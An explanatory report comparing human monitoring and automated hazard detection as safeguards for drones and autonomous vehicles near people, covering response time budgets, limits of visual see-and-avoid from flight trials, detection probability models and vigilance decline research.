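# Human Monitoring and Automated Hazard Detection as Safeguards for Autonomous Systems near People

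## The two safeguards and the task they share

Drones inspect power lines and deliver parcels, self-driving cars carry passengers through city traffic, and robots and driverless trucks share workplaces with staff. Any of these machines can hit nearby people who do not control them. Two kinds of safeguard address that danger. In human monitoring, a person watches a machine or its surroundings and is responsible for noticing hazards and intervening. In automated hazard detection, sensors and software, usually on the machine itself, detect hazards and either warn a person or start an evasive maneuver. Regulators, manufacturers and the people who share the air and roads with these machines disagree about whether human monitoring can be enough on its own and whether the law should require automated detection.

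*Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, treats the human version of this task, "see and avoid", as a legal obligation for pilots, who must look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. A drone has nobody on board to look out for other aircraft.

*Out of Sight* (Critchley, 2025) described how the British utility National Grid and the data firm Sees.ai inspect power lines with drones that fly close to live equipment while the pilots sit in a central control room. A light aircraft could come over a nearby hill, a few hundred feet up, towards a line that a drone is inspecting. Some pilots fly that low for work. *Cropduster vs. drone* (General Aviation News, 2024) reprinted an anonymous report from a crop-spraying pilot who was about to pass under a power line when a drone crossed on a conflicting path. The pilot had to dodge the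 drone and still try to fit under the wire.

Several people or devices could be responsible for noticing the other aircraft in time: the pilot in the cockpit, who is busy with the wire; the drone's pilot, who may be many miles away; a colleague standing in the field; or a receiver or camera on the drone. GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) explains that current American rules give the job to the drone's operator, who must keep the drone in sight and watch the airspace around it unless the FAA grants a waiver. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the deadline for a final rule on routine flights out of sight was 7 December 2026.

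### The steps and the time they take

Whoever or whatever does the job, the work is the same:

1. Detect: register that something is there, whether as a dot, a sound or a radio signal.
2. Recognise: establish what it is, for instance an aircraft and not a bird.
3. Judge: work out whether the two paths will meet.
4. Decide: choose a response, which may be to do nothing.
5. Act: give the command and move the machine far enough.
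6. Confirm: check that the gap is opening, and correct the response if it is not.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives a similar list for drones: detect, decide, command, execute and feedback loop. The six steps above list recognising and judging separately because a person or a sensor can detect an object but misidentify it or misjudge its path. Both lists include feedback, which is needed because one manoeuvre may not be enough if the other aircraft also turns. *Annex D* (2024), part of the same risk-assessment method, describes avoidance in flight as a loop that keeps changing the geometry of an encounter using real-time information.

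*Airprox Report No 2026042* (2026), from the UK Airprox Board, which reviews near misses in British airspace, describes an encounter in Northumberland on 10 April 2026 that followed the steps almost in order. A pilot was surveying a prison with a drone, and had it in sight, when they heard an aircraft. The pilot was still searching the sky for it when the drone's controller gave an "aircraft approaching" warning. The pilot paused the survey and used the display to locate the aircraft, which was 3,000 feet away and closing. Judging that it would pass overhead, the pilot brought the drone down at once. The aircraft, a small two-seater, passed about 340 feet above the drone and a tenth of a nautical mile to the side. The two-seater's pilot never saw the drone. The Board concluded that there had been no risk of collision.

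Whether a safeguard works depends on whether all six steps fit into the time before the paths meet. That time budget has a simple form:

*time available = detection distance ÷ closing speed*

and the safeguard can succeed only if

*time available > time to detect + recognise + judge + decide + act + confirm.*

Detection distance is the range at which the hazard first becomes detectable, so the seconds an observer spends scanning the wrong part of the sky use up part of the time budget. Closing speed is the rate at which the gap shrinks. When two aircraft meet head-on, it is the sum of their speeds. A hovering drone adds nothing to it.

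In the Northumberland case, the aircraft's reported speed was 85 knots, or about 143 feet per second. Flying straight at a stationary drone from 3,000 feet away, it would have arrived in 21 seconds. If the drone had been flying straight toward the aircraft at its own reported speed of 24 knots, they would have met in about 16 seconds. Assuming these simplified paths, pausing the survey added up to five seconds, before the pilot had chosen any other response.

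A pilot has much less time to respond when a second person has to pass on the warning. For flights in which ground observers watch the sky on the pilot's behalf, EASA assumes that an observer cannot detect traffic beyond 2 nautical miles, though it warns that this distance varies with the weather, the size of the aircraft and the closing rate. It also advises that communication between observer and pilot should take less than 15 seconds. An aircraft at 120 knots covers 2 nautical miles in 60 seconds, so a 15-second message uses a quarter of the available time. If haze or a small airframe cuts the detection distance to half a nautical mile, the message uses all of it. General Aviation News' *Rash of mid-air collisions leads FAA to update see and avoid AC* (2022) reported that the FAA estimates a pilot in a cockpit, who needs no messenger, takes 12.5 seconds to identify another aircraft, react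 and avoid it.

Hazards are closer on a road. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres each second, so if a pedestrian steps into view 40 metres ahead, the car has just under three seconds to respond, including braking. The only ways to gain more time are to detect the hazard from farther away or to approach it more slowly. Otherwise, the steps of the response have to take less time.

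### Where the person is, and what the automation does

A person who monitors can hold one of three positions, and each changes the budget.

An observer outside the machine has a direct view and can hear an engine before seeing anything. In drone flying, this person is called a visual observer (EASA's term is airspace observer) and watches the sky from the ground to warn the drone's pilot of other aircraft. The observer usually has no controls, so the time taken to pass on a warning adds to the total response time. The UK Airprox Board (2025) described a police training flight at a former airfield in Essex during which the operator's equipment first warned of an approaching light aircraft. Shortly afterwards, the observer saw it and told the operator to descend. A pilot who keeps the drone in sight has both the outside view and the controls, so this message isn't needed.

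A supervisor inside the machine sees roughly what the machine is heading for and has the controls within reach. The standard example is the safety driver, who sits in a self-driving vehicle and whose task is to take over when it errs. No message or radio link delays the response. But because the vehicle is already driving itself, the safety driver has to judge whether the automation is about to respond to a hazard or has missed it, which an ordinary driver never has to do. Waiting to find out uses up the time left to respond, and intervening too early interrupts a machine that may have been doing the right thing.

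A remote supervisor, like the pilots in National Grid's control room, depends on sensors and a data link. Delay can occur both when data travels to the screen and when the command goes back. GAO, the audit office of the United States Congress, met one commercial operator whose staff track nearby aircraft from an operations centre and direct its drones away from them. The staff watch the output of a receiver and could not detect aircraft without it. Remote human monitoring therefore already includes some automated detection, and the practical question is how many of the steps the equipment performs.

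Automation that only warns detects the hazard and perhaps recognises it, but leaves the rest to a person, so the total response time still includes that person's reaction time. Automation that acts carries out the whole sequence, including the manoeuvre. According to GAO, most of the available drone equipment relies on the operator to avoid the hazard, although some drones carry software that can use a sensor's input to steer away without help. EASA touches on the reason for preferring automation that acts in its guidance on parachutes and similar devices that soften a crash, where it says automatic activation may be necessary when reaction time is critical or when the operator cannot tell that the device is needed. The drawback is that nobody checks the detection before the machine moves.

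### Misses, false alarms and silent aircraft

Both people and sensors sometimes fail to report a hazard that is present (a miss) or report one that is absent (a false alarm). GAO's interviewees mentioned acoustic sensors that pick up wind or highway traffic, and cameras that have difficulty telling aircraft from birds and may work less well in cloud.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, because every detector, human or electronic, needs some threshold of evidence before it reports. For example, a camera system might encounter 10 aircraft and 1,000 birds. At a sensitive setting, it might report 9 of the aircraft and 100 of the birds, giving its operator 109 alarms, of which about one in twelve is real. At a stricter setting, it might report only 10 birds but miss 3 aircraft instead of 1. Adjusting the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once. That requires a better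 camera, better software or a second source of information.

The right setting depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm from a warning system distracts the operator, and repeated false alarms may reduce the operator's trust. When the automation acts, the same error causes an unnecessary manoeuvre. A drone that drops 50 feet over an empty field loses a little time, whereas a car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a collision behind it. The rarity of real hazards makes the problem worse. In the example, the system correctly classified about 90 per cent of the birds even at its sensitive setting, but birds still caused nearly all the alarms.

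A hazard is far easier to detect when it broadcasts its position. Aircraft that do this electronically are called cooperative, as opposed to non-cooperative. They usually use ADS-B Out, which transmits a satellite-derived position, altitude and velocity; ADS-B In receives such broadcasts from other aircraft. GAO notes that the signal goes out at least once a second, whereas a radar sweep takes 5 to 12 seconds. An aircraft at 120 knots moves about 200 feet in one second and more than 2,400 feet in twelve, so the faster updates also make its path easier to judge.

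A receiver cannot detect an aircraft that transmits nothing. Gliders and balloons often have no electrical system to power a transmitter, and American rules also exempt some crop dusters and helicopters that stay low and outside the airspace where broadcasting is required. If 20 aircraft cross a power line in a month and 15 of them broadcast, even a perfect receiver finds only 15. A camera that finds three of the other five brings the total to 18.

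Cooperation can also be one-way. In Northumberland, the light aircraft was broadcasting, and the drone's equipment alerted the drone's pilot. The aircraft also carried a receiver, but it registered nothing from the drone, so only the drone's pilot was dealing with a cooperative hazard. Pedestrians are non-cooperative hazards to almost every machine that approaches them.

### What "sufficient" means

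The risk ratio measures the effect of the whole sequence by dividing the rate of a bad outcome with the safeguard by the rate without it. Counting detections does not show how much safer people are, because an aircraft that the safeguard missed might have passed at a harmless distance anyway, and one that it detected might still come too close. For drones, the bad outcome is often a near mid-air collision, defined here as an approach within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If 1,000 encounters would produce 50 of these when nobody reacts, and a safeguard reduces the number to 10, the risk ratio is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. A lower ratio is better, and a ratio above 1 would mean that the safeguard did harm. The 10 should include any near mid-air collisions that happened only because the drone moved.

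Some analysts count a milder outcome, the loss of "well clear", which is the larger distance aircraft should keep from each other. A small drone is well clear if it is at least 2,000 feet away horizontally or 250 feet away vertically. The two aircraft in Northumberland were much closer than 2,000 feet horizontally, but they were still well clear by this definition because they were about 340 feet apart in height. A ratio calculated for one outcome may not hold for the other.

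A safeguard is sufficient if it alone keeps the remaining risk at or below a stated level. The drone pilot in Northumberland was listening for engines and also had an electronic alert, so the good outcome does not show whether either safeguard would have been enough without the other.

The definition also leaves open where the stated level comes from, which can be a fixed number. EASA sets a target of fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours in airspace where pilots mainly keep themselves apart, and fewer than one per billion flight hours where air traffic controllers separate the traffic. These targets are meant to ensure that drones pose no greater risk to outsiders than crewed aviation does, and the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* adopts the same principle. Whether a safeguard is good enough to meet a fixed target depends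 heavily on where it is used. According to EASA, crewed aircraft are so scarce in parts of northern Sweden that a drone could meet the target there with no in-flight safeguard.

The standard could also be set at the performance of an ordinary human operator. This is intuitive, but someone has to decide whether "ordinary" means the average operator, including tired and distracted ones, or a careful operator on a good day. It also builds human limits into the standard, so if people are bad at spotting small aircraft, a mediocre sensor will pass. EASA's method comes close to this approach. It accepts watching by the pilot or by observers as adequate in-flight mitigation at every level of air risk, while drones that fly out of sight without observers must meet performance requirements that rise with the expected traffic.

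In many cases, the best available alternative is the strictest of the three levels. A safeguard can meet a fixed target and outperform the ordinary operator but still fall short because a better one is available. Invented figures show how much the verdict can depend on the level used. The example uses the safeguard with a risk ratio of 0.2, on the assumption that the ratio also holds for actual collisions. The unprotected rate is 10 collisions per 10 million flight hours in a busier area and 3 in a quieter one. An ordinary operator has a ratio of 0.4, and the best alternative has a ratio of 0.1.

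| Yardstick | Level to meet | Busier area | Quieter area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed risk level | Fewer than 1 collision per 10 million hours | Not sufficient (2) | Sufficient (0.6) |
| Ordinary human operator | Risk ratio of 0.4 | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Best available alternative | Risk ratio of 0.1 | Not sufficient | Not sufficient |

"Best" also needs care, because a safeguard can bring risks of its own. One drone company told GAO that extra sensors add size and weight, and that a heavier drone does more damage if it does hit an aircraft. A comparison of alternatives has to count that extra damage along with the collisions the sensors prevent.

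## How far away people can see a hazard

The distance at which a person detects a hazard determines how much time remains for every later step, and without instruments that distance depends on eyesight. *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle* (Hobbs, 1991) is the classic account of the limits of relying on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. Hobbs wrote it for Australia's air safety investigators, who had promised to examine the practice after two light aircraft collided in good visibility at Coolangatta, Queensland, in May 1988, killing four people. He accepted that pilots prevent many collisions by looking out, but he found so many weaknesses that he advised against giving the method a significant role in future air traffic systems. Most of these weaknesses come from the eye and the geometry of a collision, so they also affect a person watching from the ground.

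### How small an object the eye can resolve

The eye can resolve detail down to about one arc-minute, a sixtieth of a degree, according to the review of earlier research in *Validation of Visual Operation Standards for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023). The report is from project A46, which tested visual observers and was run by ASSURE, an alliance of universities that studies drones for the FAA. An object one metre wide fills one arc-minute at about 3.4 kilometres.

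At that size an aircraft is a dot at best, and an observer needs a larger image to recognise it. Hobbs cited a threshold of 12 arc-minutes from an American accident report, and 24 to 36 arc-minutes for poorer conditions. He warned that no single figure can be right, because sharpness varies so much across the retina. Simple geometry turns the two lower thresholds into distances:

| Object | Width | Fills 1 arc-minute at | Fills 12 arc-minutes at |
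|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, wingtip to wingtip | 11 m | 38 km | 3.2 km |
| Its fuselage, from the front | 1.5 m | 5.2 km | 430 m |
| Small drone | 0.35 m | 1.2 km | 100 m |

An aircraft's wings are thin from the front and may be invisible at a distance, so the fuselage can be a better guide to when an observer would recognise the aircraft. If the observer needs the fuselage to span 12 arc-minutes and the aircraft approaches at 100 metres per second, they would recognise it about four seconds before it arrived.

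An approaching aircraft also looks small until shortly before impact, because its apparent size doubles only when the distance halves. Hobbs illustrated this with a light aircraft and a military jet closing at 600 knots. The oncoming aircraft fills half a degree of the view three seconds before impact, one degree at 1.5 seconds, and two degrees at 0.75 seconds.

Only the fovea, the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision, and it covers a small part of the view. Five degrees away from it, daylight sharpness falls to a quarter of its level at the fovea. People therefore tend to notice an aircraft first in the corner of the eye, where vision is poor, and must then look straight at it to identify it. Fatigue, stress and even a moderate workload narrow the useful field of view further. In NASA experiments that Hobbs described, a second task cut pilots' eye movements by up to 60 per cent.

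### Searching the sky

The area of sharp vision is so small that a person has to move it around to search. The eyes jump from point to point and take in detail only when they pause. At the time of Hobbs's report, the FAA advised moving the eyes in steps of ten degrees or less and pausing for about one second at each stop. With ten-degree steps, scanning an area 180 degrees wide and 30 degrees high takes 18 × 3 = 54 stops, or about 54 seconds. Two aircraft closing at 160 knots cover 2.4 nautical miles in that time. Hobbs also quoted a more pessimistic calculation of 2,700 stops and about 15 minutes for the same area.

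Few people search that methodically. They look less at the edges of the windscreen than at the middle, and they leave gaps between one stop and the next. Pilots also have other things to look at, and in an American study from 1976, private pilots spent about half their time looking outside.

When people look into an empty blue sky, their eyes have nothing to focus on and settle at a distance of about 56 centimetres, which blurs anything far away. A dirty windscreen or a window post can also keep their eyes focused nearby. A young person needs about one second to refocus, and Hobbs thought the average pilot probably needs several.

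The wings, the nose, the instrument panel and the person in the next seat hide part of the sky from a pilot. A window post wider than the distance between the eyes blocks some of the view completely and leaves other areas visible to only one eye. In those areas, the eye's blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eyeball, can hide an aircraft because the other eye cannot fill the gap. At 200 metres, the blind spot covers a circle about 18 metres across. Hobbs considered this an unlikely but possible cause of accidents.

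Light affects visibility as much as size does. A glare source half as bright as the general surroundings reduces visual effectiveness by 42 per cent when it is 40 degrees from the line of sight, and by 84 per cent when it is 5 degrees away, so an aircraft near the sun is very hard to find. Contrast with the background matters more than colour. A dark aircraft stands out against bright sky and a pale one against forest, though haze reduces the contrast in both cases. Clouds and ground features also blur an aircraft's outline, especially when it is seen from the corner of the eye.

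Brighter paint and lights are of limited help in spotting an aircraft. In trials in 1961, the aircraft was darker than its background in 80 per cent of first sightings, so fluorescent paint would often have reduced the contrast. A flashing light needs more than 100,000 candelas to be visible at three nautical miles in full daylight, but most aircraft strobes of the time produced between 100 and 400. In US Air Force tests in 1976, observers always saw the aircraft before its strobe.

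### Why a collision course looks still

Human vision is good at detecting movement, but an aircraft on a collision course hardly moves in the other pilot's view. Suppose two straight flight paths cross. Aircraft A is 2 kilometres from the crossing point and flies at 50 metres per second, while aircraft B is 4 kilometres away and flies at 100 metres per second. Both will arrive in 40 seconds. After 20 seconds, they are 1 and 2 kilometres from the crossing point. The triangle formed by the two aircraft and the crossing point is half as large but has the same shape, so each pilot still sees the other aircraft in the same direction, only bigger.

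If two aircraft hold their course and speed, and one appears to move across the other's windscreen, it will pass ahead or behind. Movement makes traffic easier to notice, so the traffic that pilots notice most easily is often harmless.

The pilot of the slower aircraft has an extra disadvantage, because a faster aircraft can approach from any direction, including from behind, where the pilot has no window. The slower aircraft is always somewhere in front of the faster one.

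A hovering drone straight ahead of an aircraft also appears motionless to the pilot. In one trial, pilots saw a drone on 12 of 40 approaches. They saw it on only 3 of the 22 approaches when it was motionless, which leaves 9 of the 18 when it was moving. The numbers are small, but the difference is large and in the direction expected from the geometry. Airport tower controllers don't have to fly an aircraft or see past its wings, but in a separate study they spotted the drone in only 19 of 72 attempts.

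### What pilots saw in flight tests

The American researcher John Andrews measured the combined effect of these limits in flight. Hobbs described one of his experiments, in which 24 general aviation pilots flew a light aircraft across country, believing they were in a study of workload. They were supposed to call out any traffic they saw, but did not know that a second aircraft would fly several near-collision courses towards them. Although their workload was low at the time, they saw the other aircraft in 36 of 64 encounters, or 56 per cent.

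ASSURE's *Validation of Low-Altitude Detect and Avoid Standards* (2023) describes a larger version of this experiment, project A23. Pilots from a flight school in Mississippi flew light aircraft, mostly Cessna 172s, along routes that repeatedly brought them near another aircraft. The researchers told the pilots the study was about workload and revealed the planned encounters only afterwards. When a pilot called out an aircraft, a researcher in the back seat logged the time. A safety pilot in the right-hand seat had a traffic display and kept the aircraft at least 500 feet apart vertically. The report's summary gives the number of pilots as 59, but a later passage gives it as 45 individuals, some of whom took part more than once.

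In 298 encounters with another fixed-wing aircraft, the pilots saw the other aircraft 143 times and missed it 155 times. When they did see it, the average distance was 1.04 nautical miles, which left about 23 seconds at the average closing speed of 160 knots. That average overstates the pilots' performance because it excludes the misses. Across all encounters, 80 per cent of the aircraft were still unseen at 1 nautical mile. More than half were still unseen at a quarter of a mile, when less than six seconds remained. The FAA estimates that reacting takes 12.5 seconds.

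Some misses were less serious than others, since only 175 of the 298 encounters brought the aircraft within 2,000 feet of each other horizontally. But the aircraft that pilots saw came about as close as the ones they missed, so distance alone does not explain the misses.

Time spent looking outside explains part of the variation. The researchers measured this time from cockpit video and found that pilots who met the FAA's recommended ratio of four parts outside to one part inside generally saw more aircraft. One pilot with 1,040 hours of experience estimated spending 80 per cent of the time looking outside, but actually spent 43 per cent and saw 2 of 8 aircraft. Another pilot, with 80 hours of experience, looked outside for 85 per cent of the time and saw all 8. These cases are not typical, because ASSURE chose them to show how much pilots' estimates can differ from their behaviour.

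ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) describes Project A65, which added 78 pilots from the same school, for a total of 137. The new participants wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers also used encounters that were rare or absent in A23, including slow overtakes and encounters with helicopters and a drone with an 18-foot wingspan.

| Encounter | Seen | Average distance when seen |
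|---|---|---|
| A23: light aircraft, mostly head-on or crossing | 143 of 298 | 1.04 nautical miles |
| A65: overtaking a light aircraft | 55 of 60 | 1.35 nautical miles |
| A65: overtaking a helicopter | 15 of 33 | 0.77 nautical miles |
| A65: helicopter head-on | 6 of 24 | 0.45 nautical miles |
| A65: helicopter crossing from the left | 8 of 11 | 0.73 nautical miles |
| A65: helicopter crossing from the right | 4 of 11 | 1.02 nautical miles |
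| A65: overtaking the drone | 22 of 50 | 0.34 nautical miles |

The A65 counts total 110 sightings in 189 encounters, or 58 per cent, although the report's text gives an overall figure of 43 per cent. The overall rate means little because it depends on the mix of encounters. Pilots who overtook a light aircraft approached it slowly and looked down on the full area of its wings. Pilots who met a helicopter head-on had less time and a smaller target. The drone's wingspan was half that of the light aircraft, and pilots saw it at about a quarter of the distance. Many delivery and inspection drones are far smaller than this one.

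The eye-tracking glasses also showed that less experienced pilots tended to search a narrower range of angles than more experienced pilots. The researchers illustrated this with gaze maps of individual pilots, so it is weaker evidence than the sighting counts.

These results may not fully represent ordinary flights. The researchers removed the most obvious bias by not warning the pilots about the encounters, but the pilots knew that someone was observing them for the FAA, and those in A65 wore research equipment on their faces. Of the 78 pilots in A65, 41 said they had paid more attention to traffic than usual. These 41 were no more likely than the rest to see the other aircraft, although the A23 videos suggest that pilots are poor judges of their own attention. Repetition probably had a larger influence. Some pilots said that after meeting the helicopter several times, they became more alert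 and tried to predict where it would appear next.

Other features of the tests may have reduced detection. An instructor in the right-hand seat normally helps search that side, and some pilots said the glasses narrowed their view. But the participants were mostly in their early twenties and flew in good visibility, which may have increased detection. On balance, the sighting rates are more likely to overstate than understate what a pilot would achieve on a quiet flight with no researcher on board.

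Hobbs quoted a much more favourable estimate from a 1970 report by Graham and Orr, that see and avoid prevents 97 per cent of possible collisions at closing speeds of 101 to 199 knots and 47 per cent above 400 knots. Having two pilots explains some of the difference from A23. If each had an independent 48 per cent chance of seeing the other, at least one would do so in about 73 per cent of encounters, which is still well below 97 per cent. The recent tests deserve more weight on detection because they measured sightings directly.

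### A formula for the chance of a sighting

Andrews also developed a mathematical model, and American investigators used it to estimate what the pilots could have seen before a collision between a DC-9 airliner and a small Piper at Cerritos, California. ASSURE fitted the same model to the A23 data. It treats a sighting as a matter of chance in each second of the approach. The acquisition rate, which is roughly the chance of a sighting per second while that chance is small, is

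*λ = β × A ÷ r²*

where A is the aircraft's visible area, r is its range and β is the pilot's attentiveness, a measure of how effectively the pilot searches. The quantity A ÷ r² is the patch of the view that the aircraft fills. When the distance doubles, the patch shrinks to a quarter.

To cover a whole approach, the model adds up A ÷ r² over time to give a total, Q. The probability that the pilot has seen the aircraft by then is

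*P = 1 − exp(−βQ)*

The term exp(−βQ) is the chance of missing the aircraft in every one of those seconds. The A23 report omits the "1 −" from this formula, which would give the chance of a miss instead of a sighting. It also gives β in square nautical miles per steradian (the unit of solid angle), but β has to be per steradian per second for λ to be a rate. With that correction, areas in square metres and ranges in metres need no conversion.

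As an example, take an aircraft with a visible area of 4 square metres that approaches head-on at a closing speed v of 100 metres per second. Count from a range of 10 kilometres down to 1.25 kilometres, at which point 12.5 seconds remain, the FAA's figure for reacting. For a straight approach at constant speed,

*Q = (A ÷ v) × (1 ÷ final range − 1 ÷ starting range)*

*Q = (4 ÷ 100) × (1 ÷ 1,250 − 1 ÷ 10,000) = 0.000028*

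A23's main estimate of β was 7,438, so βQ is about 0.21. This gives the pilot about a 19 per cent chance (P) of seeing the aircraft in time to avoid it.

Most of that chance comes late in the approach from 10 to 1.25 kilometres, which lasts 87.5 seconds. The final 12.5 seconds contribute four-sevenths of Q, while the first 50 seconds contribute one-seventh. Searching early is therefore much less productive than the length of the approach might suggest. Either doubling the visible area or halving the closing speed over the same distances raises the probability to about 34 per cent. With a hundredth of the area, as a small drone might have, the probability drops to about 0.2 per cent.

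The calculation ignores haze. The full model accounts for it by multiplying λ by exp(−2.996 × r ÷ R), where R is the visibility. Both A23 and A65 assumed a visibility of 10 nautical miles, which counts as clear weather. Even at that visibility, haze reduces the 19 per cent to about 13 per cent.

The value of β is much less certain than the formula makes it appear. Andrews's standard figure from the 1980s was 17,000, more than twice A23's. The difference could suggest that pilots have become worse at looking out, but it comes mainly from an assumption about where they can look. Andrews counted only aircraft within a fairly narrow window, up to 60 degrees to either side and 10 degrees up or down. ASSURE fitted β to the A23 encounters with several different fields of view:

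| Assumed field of view | β | Chance of a sighting in the example, haze ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews's narrow window | 17,988 | 40% |
| Measured view from a Cessna cockpit | 9,401 | 23% |
| A wider window from a 2023 study | 8,563 | 21% |
| All directions | 5,819 | 15% |
| All directions, with attention strongest straight ahead | 7,438 | 19% |

With Andrews's window, the recent pilots did about as well as his. A wider window lowers β because it includes time when an aircraft was off to the side, where few pilots looked. The 7,438 figure comes from a version in which attention fades gradually away from straight ahead, which is more realistic than a sharp edge. The fits with fixed windows also exclude sightings closer than 0.3 nautical miles, because the formula is known to fail at short range.

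A65's risk-ratio simulations used a β of 2,859. In the example, this gives a βQ of 0.08 and a probability of about 8 per cent, less than half the A23 result. A likely reason for the gap is that ASSURE fitted the model to new types of traffic, including helicopters. Pilots missed 46 of the 79 helicopters, even though nearly half of the helicopter encounters came within 500 feet horizontally. Misses at such short range lower β sharply, because A ÷ r² is large and the model therefore gives a high probability of a sighting. The A65 pilots were also less experienced. They averaged 183 hours in simple single-engine aircraft, compared with 325 in A23, and 13 per cent were instructors, compared with 85 per cent. The data do not separate these causes, and the table shows that choices in the analysis alone can change β by a factor of three.

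For this reason, a calculation that relies on a single β should also show the results for the other values. In the example, the pilot's chance of seeing the aircraft in time has a plausible range of 8 to 40 per cent before accounting for haze. Even at 40 per cent, the pilot usually fails to see it in time. All of these values are for pilots without a traffic warning. In Andrews's trials, a warning made the search about eight times as effective.

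### What observers on the ground can see

Unlike a pilot, a visual observer has no wing or window post in the way and no aircraft to fly. The observer may also find it easier to notice an aircraft on a collision course with a drone some distance away, because the aircraft is not heading for the observer and so moves across their view.

In project A46, ASSURE tested observers at two sites. The New Mexico team ran preliminary trials over three days in September 2022 with a small two-seat aircraft. The main tests in Kansas lasted eight days and used a Cessna 172 and a Cirrus SR20. Observers stood at fixed stations while an aircraft flew towards a drone's operating area, and the researchers recorded how far away the aircraft was when the observer saw it. They also tested the observers' eyesight and recorded light and noise levels.

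In 89.5 per cent of runs at one site, observers detected the aircraft while it was still at least 1 mile away. They detected it at 2 miles or more in 22.6 per cent of runs and at 3 miles or more in 3.3 per cent, so the first sighting came between 1 and 2 miles in about two-thirds of runs. The report's summary describes the observers as 89.5 per cent effective at identifying an aircraft "within 1 mile", which wrongly suggests that they missed about one in ten at close range.

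This is much better than the pilots' record in A23, where they had still not seen four out of five aircraft at 1 nautical mile. EASA's limit of 2 nautical miles for observers is reasonable as a maximum, but an operator who planned on that distance would have too little time in more than three-quarters of the A46 runs.

However, the comparison with pilots is not fair. The A46 observers were trained for the task, knew they had to find an aircraft, and saw one arrive run after run. The A23 pilots had no such warning and also had to fly. Knowledge of the test therefore probably raised the A46 distances more than it raised the pilots' results. The A46 distances are best read as what a prepared observer can do over a short session, whereas an observer at a real power line may stand for hours without seeing any traffic. Observers without aviation experience also performed worse than those with it,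 which matters for operators who recruit a colleague as an observer.

Observers have to estimate an aircraft's distance as well as detect it, and they estimate distance poorly. According to ASSURE's review of earlier work, Vance and colleagues (2017) found observers 2.5 times as likely to overestimate a distance as to underestimate it. The observers also tended to overestimate how fast the gap was closing, which might make them call for action sooner. But the drone's pilot may hear only the distance, and if an observer reports an aircraft at 2 miles when it is at 1, the pilot has half as much time as the message implies.

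## How long people stay watchful

A person can have a clear view of a hazard and still miss it. The observers in ASSURE's trials saw an aircraft arrive in every run, but most people who monitor a machine wait much longer for anything to happen. During such a wait, people usually become worse at detecting what they are waiting for, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

### Mackworth's clock

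The British psychologist Norman Mackworth began to measure the decline in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force, which suspected that its radar operators became less reliable as a watch went on. He replaced the radar screen with a blank clock face, around which a pointer moved in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched for two hours and had to respond to every double step. They detected about 85 per cent at first. The rate had fallen by about ten percentage points after half an hour, and it declined more slowly for the rest of the watch.

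*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports Mackworth's finding that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which counts against safety arrangements that rely on telling people to concentrate.

The decline affects speed as well as detection. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, volunteers watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As time passed, they missed more double steps and responded more slowly to the light. A watcher late in a shift therefore has less time to deal with the hazards they do notice. In the experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

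Mackworth's volunteers still caught roughly three-quarters of the double steps at the end of the session. But most of the decline in detection came early, so replacing observers every two hours would prevent little of it.

### Lost sensitivity or growing reluctance

A person who misses a target may have been unable to tell it from the background, or may have noticed something and decided it was not worth reporting. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate these two causes by counting false alarms as well as misses.

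The theory assumes that each look provides some amount of evidence, which is greater on average when a target is present. The observer reports a target when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with a target and without one, measured in standard deviations. The position of the criterion is c, and a higher value means a more reluctant observer:

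*d′ = z(H) − z(F)*

*c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]*

H is the share of targets that the observer reports, and F is the share of non-targets that the observer reports by mistake. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The following invented example starts with an observer who detects 85 per cent of targets and later detects only 74 per cent. Three different changes could produce that fall:

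| Observer | Targets detected | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of the watch | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 74% | 2% | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Later, less able to see the difference | 74% | 11% | 1.89 | 0.30 |
| Later, not attending 13% of the time | 74% | 4% | 2.35 | 0.53 |

False alarms fall along with detections when observers become more reluctant to report a hazard, but rise when observers become less sensitive. Lapses of attention are harder to identify. A daydreaming observer reports nothing, so both rates fall by the same proportion, and the formulas show lower sensitivity and greater reluctance even though neither has changed.

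Researchers have disagreed about the cause since they first applied the theory. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers became more reluctant to report signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Raja Parasuraman offered a partial solution in 1979. In one of his experiments, people listened to 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise. Others listened for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they could recognise only by comparing it with their memory of the normal one. All the groups became more reluctant, but sensitivity fell only in the group that compared sounds from memory at the faster rate.

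In 1995, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in most of them, with a median effect size of 0.55, which researchers usually regard as moderate. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many such results could be artefacts. An observer who already makes almost no false alarms cannot make many fewer, so if they grow more reluctant to report a signal, only their detections fall noticeably. The formula then gives a lower sensitivity even if their actual sensitivity has not changed.

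Thomson and colleagues tested their argument against sensitivity loss by asking people to report words for four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which caused more false alarms than ordinary objects did. When the researchers compared the targets only with these similar words, people still became more reluctant to report a target over time, but their sensitivity no longer fell. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier evidence, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics that rejecting sensitivity loss in general goes too far.

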